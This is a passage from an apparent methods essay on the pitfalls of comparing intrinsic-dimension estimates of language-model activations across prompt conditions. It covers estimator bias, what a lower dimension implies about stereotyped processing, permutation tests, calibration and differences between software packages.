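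Pairs of near-identical prompts are especially damaging. Suppose every activation has a near twin at distance 0.1 and its next neighbour is at distance 1. Every neighbour ratio is then 10, and the likelihood form of Two-NN returns

1 / ln 10 = 0.43

The result is the same whether the pairs lie along a line or fill fifty dimensions. The default line fit in *Source code for id_estimation*, from the Python package DADApy, leaves out the largest tenth of the ratios and would return an estimate of 0.32.

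An estimate below 1 is an obvious warning, but a smaller number of twins could go unnoticed. If a tenth of the points in a ten-dimensional cloud were twins, the likelihood form would return about 3. The line fit would discard the twins' ratios but would still return only about 6.5, because the remaining ratios keep their ranks in the full sample. Including paraphrases in only one condition could therefore produce a large difference in ID without any change in the model.

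Exact duplicates leave μ undefined, and software packages handle them differently. DADApy can warn that zero distances may compromise its results, while dpaclustering's *Source code for Pipeline.twoNN* removes duplicate points before finding neighbours. Duplicates left in the data also affect other points. If a point's two nearest neighbours are copies of each other, they are equally far from it, so its μ is exactly 1, which pushes the estimate up.

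### A few points can also raise the estimate

The same mechanism can operate without exact copies. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) studied embedding tables, which list a model's starting vector for each token in its vocabulary. Most tables contain a group of unusually short vectors. Two ordinary vectors of length ρ are nearly at right angles in a high-dimensional space, so they are about 1.4ρ apart, but a very short vector is only about ρ from either of them. Many tokens therefore have two short vectors as their nearest neighbours, at almost the same distance. The ratio of the two distances is then close to 1, which makes the estimate too high.

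In the table of GLM-4.7, a large Chinese model, removing the shortest 10% of vectors lowered the Two-NN estimate from 40 to 17, while removing a random 10% raised it slightly, to 42. The short vectors also explain an earlier finding that the ID of Pythia's tables grows with model size. With all vectors included, the Levina-Bickel estimate rose from 27 for the 160-million-parameter model to 122 for the 12-billion-parameter model. After Quemy removed the short vectors, it stayed between about 10 and 17.

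A few hundred very short or empty prompts in one condition could raise its ID in the same way, if their activations lay near the centre of the cloud. The effect may be weaker in prompt activations than in embedding tables.

### Shared endings, length and topic

Prompt formats differ widely in how many different endings they have. Chat prompts often end with the same marker for the start of the model's reply, and multiple-choice prompts often end with "Answer:". When all the prompts end with the same token, the formula gives a local estimate at any scale, whereas passages cut off at random end with many different tokens. A difference between the estimates for chat prompts and ordinary passages might therefore reflect the endings more than the model's processing, though no one seems to have tested this directly.

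In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) controlled the endings in most of their comparisons. In one comparison, they joined four short clauses with either "and" or "that", as in "The blacksmith is babbling that the politicians are doubting". Every sentence ended in a verb form such as "listening", and the two versions differed only in the joining word. In all six models they tested, the Two-NN estimate was higher for "that", usually from around the middle-layer peak onwards. Grammatical structure can therefore change the ID even when vocabulary, length and endings match.

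In another comparison, the final words varied more from sentence to sentence, and the ID tended to fall across layers in both conditions. Baroni and colleagues warn that this variety may have shaped the overall profile regardless of the contrast they were studying. They also found that the maximum ID largely followed input length. It was highest for 100-word passages, lower for 18-word sentences, and lower still for two sets averaging 8 and 13 words. The sets differed in other ways too, so length may not be the only cause.

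Topic and genre probably matter as well. Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, estimated a local ID for each of many short excerpts, using its 1,000 nearest neighbours among 15,000 reference excerpts. All the excerpts ended at a full stop, so differences in the final word can't explain the results. In the middle layers, ID tended to be low for excerpts with many common nouns and long words, which are typical of technical writing, and high for those with more pronouns and explicit subjects, which are typical of stories and informal writing. Together, 46 features covering grammar, length and word frequency predicted 44 to 55% of the variation in ID at these layers. In the early layers, the number of tokens was the strongest predictor.

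A condition with more technical prompts might therefore have a lower average ID even if the model handled each kind of text the same way in both conditions. But Domenichelli and colleagues could not fully separate grammar from topic and genre, and they measured every excerpt against the same mixed reference set. In a cloud made only of technical excerpts, each point would have different neighbours, and the result might differ. Osman and colleagues suggest that specialised texts may form tighter clusters than general ones, which could change the regime as repeated words do, but they leave this for future work.

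## Does a lower dimension mean more stereotyped computation?

If two conditions have matched inputs and sample sizes but one still has a clearly lower ID, the model's activations in that condition vary in fewer independent directions, at least at the scale the estimator uses. This makes more stereotyped processing somewhat more likely but doesn't establish it, because ID doesn't measure how much the activations vary or how the model computed them.

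### The case for the inference

Imagine a model that answers customer complaints. The messages differ in length, vocabulary and story, but the model reduces each one to two numbers, the size of the refund requested and the customer's level of anger, and bases its reply on these alone. From then on, every activation h is a function of two numbers:

h = g(a, b)

If g satisfies the Lipschitz condition, the cloud of activations has at most two dimensions, however varied the messages were. In general, a routine with k free settings produces a cloud of at most k dimensions. A model that kept more details of each message would usually produce a cloud with more dimensions. We would therefore expect a low ID from a single narrow routine, so a low ID is some evidence of such a routine. The more often a low ID arises in other ways, the weaker this evidence is.

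The inference also requires ID to reflect what a model does, not just how varied its inputs are. The best evidence that it does comes from Lee and colleagues, who followed Pythia models through training. They compared template sentences with 12 free choices to those with 3, both intact and shuffled. For intact sentences, the ID gap between the two templates persisted through training. For shuffled sentences, the gap was present early but collapsed about a thousand steps in, around the time the models' scores on language tasks began to rise sharply, and it had mostly disappeared by the end. The inputs were the same throughout, so changes in the model must explain this difference.

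But in the same experiments, the conclusion depends on the measure. In the trained models, shuffling lowered the ID but raised the linear dimension, the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. Processing of shuffled text would therefore count as more stereotyped by ID but less stereotyped by linear dimension. Lee and colleagues suggest that linear dimension reflects the surface variety of the text, while ID reflects its meaningful structure. In seven of their nine models, linear dimension had a rank correlation of at least 0.86 with the compressed file size of the dataset, a rough measure of surface variety. The correlations for ID were mostly close to zero.

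### Clouds that break the link

The inference fails on some simple clouds that we can construct ourselves:

| Cloud | True ID | Participation ratio | Total variance | Typical distance between two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed template plus tiny noise in 50 directions | 50 | 50 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| A long winding curve | 1 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| A ten-dimensional Gaussian | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.5 |
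| The same Gaussian shrunk a hundredfold | 10 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.045 |

In the template cloud, the model responds almost identically to every input, which is about as stereotyped as processing can be. Each activation is a fixed template vector of length 10, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 50 directions. But the Two-NN estimate doesn't depend on the template or the size of the noise, so with 5,000 points it would still give a dimension in the thirties.

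The winding curve described earlier has coordinates cos t, sin t and so on up to sin 50t. Two typical points on it are at right angles as seen from the origin, so they represent completely different responses by the model. The ID is still 1, because a single quantity determines the whole response. For example, t could be the size of a number in an arithmetic problem. The model might recall the answer when the number is small, estimate it when the number is large, and work digit by digit in between. If the activations changed smoothly between these methods, they would lie on a curve.

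A researcher who ranked these two clouds by ID would call the curve far more stereotyped, although its total variance is ten thousand times that of the other cloud. The two Gaussian clouds have the same ID and the same participation ratio, although every pair of responses is a hundred times closer together in one than in the other, because neither measure depends on scale.

These examples don't show that real activations behave this way. They show that an ID estimate can't rule it out.

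### Number of directions and amount of variation

Stereotyped processing means that activations vary little from input to input. Total variance measures how much they vary. It is the sum of the variances of the principal components, Σ λᵢ, and equals half the average squared distance between two randomly chosen points. ID and the participation ratio describe only the number of directions in which the activations vary.

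Neuroscientists make a similar distinction when they study shared activity among neurons. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* (2016) divides each neuron's variability into a part shared with other neurons and an independent part. Shared dimensionality is the number of separate patterns in the shared part, and percent shared variance is the percentage of each neuron's variability that is shared.

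Dimension can fall without computation becoming more stereotyped. *Selective modulation of cortical population dynamics during neuroprosthetic skill learning* describes two animals that learned to control a device with their brain activity. As they learned, the dimension of their shared activity fell, but the variance and the fraction of it that neurons shared both rose. The researchers attribute the increased coordination to more exploration, which is close to the opposite of stereotyped behaviour.

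Something similar may happen in language models. *The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo et al., 2026) compared clouds of last-token activations from ordinary prompts and from prompts containing hidden malicious instructions. The malicious prompts produced clouds that were simpler, with fewer loops, but more spread out. The paper measured topological features instead of ID, so it only shows that a simpler shape need not mean more similar activations.

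### How neuroscientists measure stereotypy

Neuroscientists who call activity stereotyped have often compared the responses directly. In *Canalization of neural dynamics by δ-protocadherins in the developing zebrafish optic tectum*, Biswas, Emond and colleagues (2026) showed nine zebrafish larvae striped patterns moving in 12 directions. The larvae's neural activity was low-dimensional, with five principal components capturing about 90% of the variance, but the researchers based their claim of stereotypy on correlations. Along each component, the average correlation between repeated trials in the same larva was above 0.9, and the correlation between different larvae was nearly as high.

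The researchers then studied larvae without a working copy of the gene *pcdh19*. These mutants differed from each other much more than normal larvae did, although each mutant responded fairly consistently from trial to trial. The researchers used five components for every group, so the loss of stereotypy did not depend on a change in the number of dimensions. *Cortical–hippocampal coupling during manifold exploration in motor cortex* (2022) similarly describes neural activity, analyzed in six dimensions throughout, that went from highly variable to stable as animals learned.

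Han and Helmchen (2025), in *Coordinated multi-level adaptations across neocortical areas during task learning*, come closer to testing whether dimension and stereotypy change together. They trained mice to tell rough sandpaper from smooth with their whiskers and recorded from three brain areas: S1, which processes touch, and two parts of the parietal cortex, PPC-RL and PPC-A. At each moment in the task, they applied principal component analysis twice, first with neurons as variables to measure how many patterns the population used, then with trials as variables to measure how reliably the neurons responded from trial to trial.

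| Area | Dimension across neurons | Variability across trials |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Fell | Unchanged |
| PPC-RL | Fell | Unchanged |
| PPC-A | Unchanged | Fell |

So in these mice, a fall in dimension never coincided with a fall in trial-to-trial variability. The two analyses use the same data but can disagree because standard principal component analysis subtracts each variable's average. This removes the average response when the variables are neurons, so the analysis describes only departures from it. When the variables are trials, a response pattern common to all trials remains, and the stronger it is, the fewer components are needed to describe the data. Two-NN is also unaffected by the average response, so it doesn't detect the template in the constructed cloud.

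The comparison with language models is limited because neuroscientists usually ask whether a brain responds the same way when the same event is repeated. A language model normally produces the same activations each time it processes the same prompt, so in that sense it is perfectly stereotyped. The claim about language models concerns different prompts, and the activations must vary somewhat between them for the model to answer correctly.

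Stereotyped activity also need not mean stereotyped behaviour. In *Corticostriatal dynamics encode the refinement of specific behavioral variability during skill learning* (2015), neural activity varied less from one movement sequence to the next as training progressed. The movements became more consistent in frequency but less consistent in duration. Neural variability still fell when the researchers compared only early and late sequences of similar frequency and duration. By analogy, a language model may produce similar answers from varied activations, or varied answers from similar activations.

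### Representation and computation

A stereotyped computation can produce high-dimensional activations. If a layer multiplies every input by the same invertible matrix, it performs the same computation each time, but its output has as many dimensions as its input. Similarly, a model might use a single mechanism to copy a name from earlier in the prompt, and its activations could still vary in many directions because the representations of names do.

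Conversely, a model can use many different mechanisms and still produce a cloud with few dimensions. Suppose it sorts its prompts into a hundred groups, runs a different procedure on each group, and stores every result as a number along the same direction. If nothing else varies, the cloud at that layer has an ID of 1. The different procedures might be detectable in earlier layers, but not from the low estimate at this one.

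Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that processing shows up in embedding dimension rather than ID, which is another reason for caution. They describe evidence that, in monkeys' motor cortex, activity for preparing a movement and activity for producing it lie along separate directions, which could keep preparation from triggering the movement. A brain could change this arrangement without changing the number of variables it encodes. But Jazayeri and Ostojic acknowledge that the general principles behind embedding dimension are unknown, so researchers can't simply replace ID with embedding dimension.

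### Other reasons for a low dimension

A simple task can produce low-dimensional activity by itself. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann et al., 2017) calculates how many dimensions a task allows, using recordings from two monkeys reaching towards targets in eight directions. The average activity during these reaches depends on two things, the time since the reach began and the direction of the target, so it lies on a surface with an ID of 2. This surface can still curve through many more linear dimensions.

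The amount of curving depends on how quickly the activity changes. If a reach lasts for a time T and the pattern of activity takes a time τ to change appreciably, the activity has only about T/τ chances to turn in a new direction. The same reasoning applies to reach direction, which covers a full circle of 2π radians and has to change by an angle Δ to produce a noticeably different pattern. Gao and colleagues combine the two into a quantity they call neural task complexity:

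NTC = (2/π) · (T/τ) · (2π/Δ) = 4T / (τΔ)

They prove that the participation ratio can't exceed either this quantity or the number of recorded neurons. The reaches lasted about 600 milliseconds, and the results were:

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Time for activity to change (τ) | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Angle for activity to change (Δ) | 1.82 radians | 1.91 radians |
| Recorded neurons | 109 | 42 |
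| Neural task complexity | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Participation ratio | 7.1 | 4.6 |

A participation ratio of 7.1 is far below the number of neurons, 109, but it is two-thirds of the limit set by the task. Gao and colleagues conclude that the activity was about as complex as the task and the activity's smoothness allowed. They argue that low dimension reveals an additional constraint in the circuit only if it is far below both the number of neurons and the task complexity. Monkey G's ratio was only about half the limit, which leaves more room for such a constraint than they suggest.

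The limit depends on the brain as well as the task, because τ and Δ describe neural activity. If neurons responded more similarly to neighbouring directions, Δ would rise and the limit would fall. In the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*, Surya Ganguli, one of the theory's developers, attributes dimensionality both to the task's complexity and to how the brain encodes it. A participation ratio close to the limit therefore doesn't rule out stereotyped responses, since those responses may have lowered the limit.

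It's also hard to calculate a useful limit for ordinary text. For a finite set of separate stimuli, Gao and colleagues' limit is the number of stimuli, so for 10,000 unrelated prompts it would be 10,000. The approach would work better for prompts that vary along known quantities, such as arithmetic problems with numbers of different sizes. Perich (2026) argues in *Dimensionality* that researchers should have expected the low dimensions found in many brain recordings, given how constrained laboratory tasks are. A narrow set of test prompts could mislead researchers studying language models in the same way.

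Low dimension can also accompany good performance. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier findings that tasks and datasets with a lower ID are easier to learn. Joshi and colleagues found a weak link in Llama models between lower final-layer ID and higher accuracy. In Han and Helmchen's mice, the leading patterns of activity distinguished the task's sounds, textures and choices better after training, including in the areas where dimension had fallen. A network that discards irrelevant variation may therefore respond more precisely to the differences that matter. Calling this "stereotyped" would be misleading if the word suggests rigidity or inattention.

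Predictability is another possible cause of a lower ID. In every comparison by Baroni and colleagues, the more complex sentences had higher surprisal, so clauses joined by "that" had a higher ID and were less predictable than those joined by "and". A model might show a lower ID for the more predictable sentences even if it processed both types in equally varied ways. A model can also be confident without its processing being stereotyped. For example, it can be certain of the capital of every country and still give a different answer for each.

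### Further measures

ID does not measure the amount of variation, so the most obvious measure to add is total variance. Many language models rescale each activation before the next part of the network uses it, and total variance should be measured after this rescaling. Otherwise, if one condition halves every activation, total variance falls by three-quarters even though the rescaling may remove the difference completely. Another useful measure is the squared length of the average activation divided by the average squared length of the individual activations. This fraction is close to 1 if every input produces nearly the same response, as in the template cloud.

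The participation ratio adds information about linear directions, but the usual estimate is too low on small samples. For a cloud with equal variance in D directions, the estimate from P points is roughly

D · P / (D + P)

With 48 points, the measured dimension is about 24 for a 50-dimensional cloud and about 32 for a 100-dimensional one, so a twofold difference in true dimension appears as a difference of about a third. Unequal sample sizes can also create a false difference, as they can with Two-NN. With 483 points, the measured dimension of the 50-dimensional cloud rises to about 45, so a condition with less data would look more stereotyped.

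Chun and colleagues trace the bias to terms that use the same data point more than once. The denominator of the participation ratio, Σ λᵢ², depends on the squared inner products between pairs of activations, and the usual calculation also pairs each activation with itself. In 50 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, the squared inner product averages about 50 for two different points but 2,600 for a point paired with itself. With 48 points, these self-pairs roughly double the denominator and so halve the ratio. Chun and colleagues remove them by averaging only over distinct points, and correct the numerator in the same way. A small bias remains because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased.

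They tested the correction on the final layer of Llama 3, using translations of 483 sentences in nine languages and one last-token activation per sentence. As they reduced the number of sentences, the corrected estimate stayed almost constant while the usual one fell. With only 48 sentences, the usual estimate was far too low at every layer, but its pattern across layers was still roughly right. The correction therefore matters most when the conditions have few prompts or unequal numbers of prompts.

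Researchers could study processing more directly by measuring the similarity between the vectors that each layer adds to the residual stream for two different prompts, then averaging over many layers and pairs of prompts. High similarity would mean that the model makes much the same changes to different inputs. Low similarity is harder to interpret, because even a single fixed operation, such as multiplication by an invertible matrix, can change different inputs in different ways.

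Interventions can test whether the model uses the same components for different prompts. A researcher could replace the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its average over many prompts, and record how much the probability of the model's original answer falls. Repeating this for every component gives a list of effects for each prompt. If the model uses one routine for all the prompts, these lists should be similar. Some components may be necessary for processing any text, so the comparison should focus on how similarity differs between the two conditions, not on its overall level.

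Han and Helmchen used light to suppress PPC-RL or PPC-A in trained mice. Suppressing either area made the mice worse at the full task, in which a tone preceded each texture. When the mice had only the texture to go on, suppressing PPC-RL still impaired them but suppressing PPC-A did not. The intervention therefore showed that the brain relied on different areas in different conditions, which the dimension of the activity could not have revealed.

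Interventions on individual components can also make a process look more varied than it is. In *A spiral attractor network drives rhythmic locomotion*, Bruno, Frost and Humphries (2017) recorded 120 to 180 neurons at a time in the isolated nervous systems of sea slugs while triggering the activity that drives crawling. In almost every case, the population settled into the same repeating, low-dimensional pattern and returned to it after a disturbance, but the contribution of individual neurons changed from one bout of crawling to the next. If language models behave similarly, a researcher who looked only at single neurons or attention heads would miss a routine that is consistent at a higher level. Testing groups of components, or directions in the residual stream, would help detect it.

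### What would confirm or refute the claim

Suppose condition A has a lower ID than condition B and the inputs are well matched. The further measures would bear on the claim that processing is more stereotyped in A as follows:

| Measure | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance after rescaling | Lower in A | The same or higher in A |
| Corrected participation ratio | Lower in A | Higher in A |
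| Similarity of the changes made at each layer | Higher in A | Lower in A |
| Similarity of the components' effects across prompts | Higher in A | The same or lower in A |

Of these results, the components' effects matter most because they concern how the model computes its answers. The participation ratio matters least because a single routine can spread its activations over many linear directions. If total variance is lower in A and the components' effects are no more alike, the model represents its inputs more similarly but may not process them by the same mechanism. If only the ID is lower, the researcher should report just that the activations vary in fewer directions.

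A single pair of conditions can't show whether ID is a good general indicator of stereotyped processing. Researchers would need to compare many pairs, including some where ID and the other measures might disagree, and count how often the condition with the lower ID also has more similar component effects. If this happened only about half the time, ID would be useless for this purpose, however accurately Two-NN estimated it.

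Small artificial networks would make a cleaner test, because researchers could choose how stereotyped the processing is. Jazayeri and Ostojic recommend network models for testing ideas about dimension partly because researchers can control both the intrinsic and the embedding dimension. One set of networks could use a single routine for all inputs, and another a different routine for each group of inputs, with the amount of content kept the same. If ID failed to separate the two sets, researchers would have little reason to trust it as a sign of stereotyped processing in a large language model, where they don't know the routines.

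## How should two conditions be compared?

A fair comparison uses matched prompts, and enough of them to show that chance can't easily explain the difference in estimated ID. In an invented example, a researcher suspects that a language model processes questions in a more stereotyped way when the prompt asks for a short answer. They write 60 prompts that ask for a long answer and 60 that ask for a short one, and record the activation at the last token of each prompt in one middle layer. Two-NN estimates an ID of 11.8 for the long-answer prompts and 9.6 for the short-answer prompts.

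The gap looks substantial, but the log of the ratio between the estimates is only 0.21. With a relative error of about 1/√N in each condition, its standard error is

√(1/60 + 1/60) ≈ 0.18

The difference is therefore 1.1 standard errors. If both conditions had the same ID, chance would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.86 to 1.76, so the short-answer prompts could have a much lower ID or a somewhat higher one.

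Even this standard error is probably too small. In simulations by Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, estimates from 500 points on a sphere varied by about 6% from sample to sample, while the formula predicts 4.5%. The same excess at 60 points would raise the standard error to about 0.23.

Some software takes its interval from the line fit, which makes the interval too narrow. The fit treats the points on the plot as independent, but sorting the ratios makes each point depend on the ones before it. When Denti applied Two-NN to 62 samples from a gene-activity experiment, the line fit gave a 95% interval of 10.0 to 10.7, while a Bayesian version of the likelihood method gave 7.8 to about 12.9 (the upper end is calculated from its formula). In the invented example, intervals with the line fit's relative width would be 11.4 to 12.2 and 9.3 to 9.9, which would wrongly suggest a clear difference.

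### Matching the prompts

The 120 questions in the example are all different, so the gap could come from the questions. The researcher should instead use each question twice, once after "Give a long answer." and once after "Give a short answer." Putting the instruction first makes both prompts end in the same words, so the researcher can record the activation at the same final token. If the endings varied from question to question, the same-word diagnostic would show whether both estimates were in the same regime.

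Matching the final word isn't always enough, because its grammatical role can still differ between conditions. Baroni and colleagues compared sentences such as "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" and "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting". The second type is harder for people to process, and it had the higher ID in the layers before the middle-layer peak. After the peak, the difference disappeared or, in four of the six models, reversed. They suggest this happened because "waiting" belongs to the nested clause only in the first type.

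Pairing can also reduce random error. If a question tends to have a large neighbour ratio in both conditions, some of the error cancels when we compare them. With a correlation of c between the paired log ratios, the standard error is roughly

√(2(1 − c)/N)

For 60 pairs and a correlation c of 0.5, the standard error is 0.13, so a gap of 0.21 would be 1.6 standard errors. The researcher can estimate c from the data. The researcher still has to build a separate cloud for each condition, because in a pooled cloud a prompt's nearest neighbour would often be its partner from the other condition.

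### Sample size and scale

If the software deletes one member of a pair as a duplicate, the researcher should drop the other too. With unpaired data, they can subsample the larger condition to the size of the smaller one. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) sampled 1,000 images from each class, or 300 in a dataset with only 500 per class, to check whether the classes really differed in ID.

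By the formula, an 80% chance of detecting a ratio of 11.8 to 9.6 requires about 370 prompts per condition, or about 600 if the errors are as large as in the sphere simulations. A correlation of 0.5 between pairs would halve both figures. The researcher should plan for the smallest difference that would matter rather than the observed gap, because gaps that attract attention in small samples tend to be larger than the real ones. The researcher should also use new questions and fix the number of prompts in advance, since adding prompts until the result becomes significant makes a false positive more likely.

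With a larger sample, Gride can also compare the conditions over a range of scales. If the short-answer prompts have the lower ID at every scale, the result doesn't depend on the choice of neighbours. If the gap appears only at the smallest scale, incidental variations in the activations may explain it. Sixty prompts allow only a narrow range of scales, because Gride with neighbours 16 and 32 already covers more than half of the points.

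### A permutation test for paired prompts

A permutation test measures how large a gap would arise if the condition labels meant nothing. For paired prompts, it works as follows:

1. Compute the log ratio of the two estimates, here 0.21.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the labels of the pair's two activations, so that each moves to the other cloud.
3. Find the nearest neighbours again in the two new clouds, estimate both IDs and record the log ratio.
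4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 9,999 results.
5. Count the results that are at least as far from zero as 0.21, add 1, and divide by 10,000. This is the p-value.

Each cloud always contains exactly one activation from each pair. Tests that ignore pairing don't guarantee this. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), for example, compared the diversity of a model's responses under two ways of eliciting values by splitting the whole dataset at random 1,000 times. Splitting paired prompts this way would put both members of about half the pairs in the same cloud. Two-NN would then often measure the distance between partners, and the shuffled estimates would be a misleading baseline.

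The paired test's p-value may not be valid when two clouds have the same ID but different distributions. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), which uses permutation to compare a model's outputs for two prompts, notes that the p-value is valid under the strict hypothesis that both sets of outputs have the same distribution. For instance, the word "short" might shift every activation by the same amount, which would leave the ID unchanged but split each shuffled cloud into two separate groups. Subtracting each condition's average activation before swapping removes a constant shift, but the test is then only approximate.

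Alternatively, the researcher can compute the neighbour ratios once, in the original clouds, and swap the ratios within pairs instead of the activations. A constant shift between the conditions then no longer affects the result. This version treats the ratios of different prompts as independent, which is only roughly true. If the two versions disagree, the conditions may differ in something other than ID.

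### Why the prompt is the unit

Suppose the researcher records 100 tokens from each prompt, giving 6,000 activations per condition. The formula would then give a standard error of 0.018, and the same gap would appear to be 11 standard errors. But the activations still come from only 60 questions, and tokens from one prompt share its subject and wording, so a few unusual questions could produce the whole gap. Recording more tokens makes the estimate for these 60 questions more precise, but provides little evidence about how the model would handle others.

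For token clouds, the researcher can instead estimate one ID per prompt and test the 60 paired differences. Vallisa and colleagues similarly computed ID within each of 539 documents before averaging. If the 60 questions come from 12 templates with five versions each, the template is the unit of analysis, and all five pairs from a template should swap labels together.

The choice of unit can change the result. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tested whether several measures of 21 models' representations were associated with the models' transfer scores. One measure had a correlation of 0.84 with the scores. Shuffling the scores freely among the models gave a p-value of 0.0001, but shuffling them only within families of related models gave 0.405. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect differences between families.

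Error bars raise the same issue. Osman and colleagues repeated each estimate on four sets of passages and found very little variation, but all four sets used the same nouns. Their error bars therefore show how much the estimate varies with the choice of passages, but not with the choice of nouns.

### Testing many layers

Testing 32 layers at the 5% level would give an 81% chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real risk is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0016 here. With 60 unpaired prompts per condition, a lower ID would then have to be below about 6.6 to differ significantly from an ID of 11.8. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) notes that this correction can be too conservative because it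 ignores the dependence between tests.

The permutation test can account for this dependence. After each round of coin tosses, the researcher swaps the same pairs at every layer and records the largest gap at any layer. An observed gap is significant if it is larger than 95% of these maxima.

Researchers could also choose the layers in advance. Baroni and colleagues located the ID peak using ordinary text and used those layers as a reference for their sentence comparisons. Without such a rule, in four of the models, a researcher comparing the two types of sentence about potters could have reported a difference in either direction by choosing the layer.

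### Calibration by simulation

An estimator that is accurate on standard shapes may be less accurate on activations, but researchers can check this by simulating point clouds that resemble their own data. *A scale-based approach to finding effective dimensionality in manifold learning* (2007) uses a simple version of this idea. It draws 1,000 samples, each the same size as the real dataset, from a Gaussian cloud of known dimension, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the range consistent with that dimension.

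For activations, the simulated clouds should also match the ambient dimension and the variance spectrum, which is the list of variances of the principal components. A Gaussian cloud with the same spectrum would have far too high an ID, as Ansuini and colleagues found for a VGG network. A curved cloud avoids this problem:

1. Choose a true dimension d and draw 60 points with d independent coordinates.
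2. Pass them through a random smooth function with 4,096 outputs.
3. Stretch or shrink the resulting cloud along its principal components until their variances match those of the real activations. This leaves the true dimension at d.
4. Apply Two-NN with the settings used for the real data, and repeat the whole process 1,000 times for each d.

A random function that bends sharply will raise the estimates. The researcher can try several functions and keep those that give about the same ratio of nearest-neighbour distance to average distance between points as in the real cloud.

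Running the full comparison on pairs of simulated clouds then shows which true differences it can detect. Even under ideal conditions, a comparison with 60 unpaired prompts per condition has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the larger ID is at least 1.67 times the smaller, such as 11.8 and 7.1. The simulations would also reveal bias in the estimates. For spherical clouds of 60 points, the approximation given earlier implies that estimates of 9.6 and 11.8 correspond to true dimensions of roughly 13 and 17.

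A quicker check is to shuffle the values along each principal component separately, much as parallel analysis shuffles coordinates. The shuffled data have roughly the same spectrum but no curved structure. If their estimated ID is no higher than that of the real activations, the sample is probably too small to reveal any such structure.

### Baseline networks

Some conditions, such as jailbreaks and ordinary requests, can't be matched word for word. The researcher can then run the same prompts through two other networks to see whether the gap in intrinsic dimension comes from the inputs. One is an untrained copy of the model, with random weights. The other is an unrelated text encoder, which turns a whole text into a single vector.

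Typical IDs differ between networks, so log ratios are easier to compare than IDs. Suppose, in the invented example, that the encoder gives 10.5 for the long-answer prompts and 9.0 for the short-answer ones. Its log ratio is 0.15, which leaves 0.05 of the model's 0.21 unexplained. This subtraction is rough, and its standard error could be about 0.26 because it combines four noisy estimates.

An untrained copy lacks the middle-layer ID peak described earlier. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) also studied networks with trained embeddings but random inner layers. On language modelling, their activations were concentrated in fewer directions than those of fully trained networks, with ten principal components accounting for more than 30% of the variance. An untrained copy might therefore show no gap between the conditions even when their inputs really differ, because its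 activations reflect too little of the text's variety.

The encoder is more sensitive to meaning than the untrained copy, but it has also learned from language and may process the prompts in some of the same ways as the model. A gap is therefore stronger evidence that the inputs are responsible when it appears in the untrained copy. Finding no gap in the encoder is stronger evidence that the inputs are not responsible than finding none in the untrained copy.

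### Software defaults

Software packages can return different IDs for the same activations. The table compares four Python packages (DADApy, dpaclustering, tdhook and scikit-dimension) and two R packages (intRinsic and Rdimtools). The details come from the packages' code, including *Source code for skdim.id._TwoNN* for scikit-dimension, *R/twoNN.R* for intRinsic, and *estimate twonn* (You, 2022) for Rdimtools.

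| Package | Default method | Default trimming | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DADApy | Line fit | Largest 10% | Warns; the user can remove them |
| scikit-dimension | Line fit | Largest 10% | No separate check |
| tdhook | Line fit | Largest ratio only | Ignores them when finding neighbours |
| dpaclustering | Line fit | None | Deletes them |
| intRinsic | Likelihood | Largest 1% | Deletes them and warns |
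| Rdimtools | Line fit | Largest ratio only | Drops infinite ratios |

Smaller differences between software packages also matter. DADApy numbers the sorted ratios from 1 and scikit-dimension numbers them from 0, which makes scikit-dimension's estimate about 5% lower with 60 points. An estimate of 11.8 would become about 11.2. With 10,000 points the difference is negligible. The dpaclustering package rounds to whole numbers, so it would report 12 and 10 in the invented example. When DADApy uses the full dataset, it returns an error of 0.0 because it hasn't estimated the error.

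Duplicates can have a much larger effect. DADApy's *Source code for base* has a function that replaces distances of zero with about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the package's Gride routine can apply it automatically. One pair of identical activations among 60 would then produce two enormous ratios and lower the smallest-scale estimate from 11.8 to below 1, but the default line fit would discard both ratios. Using the same package for both conditions doesn't solve this problem, because the more repetitive condition is likely to have more duplicates.

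### What a paper should report

A paper that compares two conditions should give readers enough detail to repeat the analysis:

- the prompts, how they were paired, and the exact token position;
- the number of points in each condition before and after removing duplicates;
- the package and version, the method and the amount of trimming;
- the ratio of the IDs with a confidence interval, at every layer and scale tested;
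- the unit that the permutation test swapped, and the correction for multiple layers;
- the smallest difference that the calibration could detect, and the results from the baseline networks.

For the original 60 prompts per condition, the researcher could report a ratio of 1.23 with an interval of 0.86 to 1.76, and say that the data don't establish which condition has the lower ID. If a larger study found a clear difference, the researcher would still need the further measures of stereotypy before calling the processing more stereotyped. Publishing each prompt's distances to its nearest neighbours would let others recompute the estimates with different trimming or a different formula without rerunning the model.
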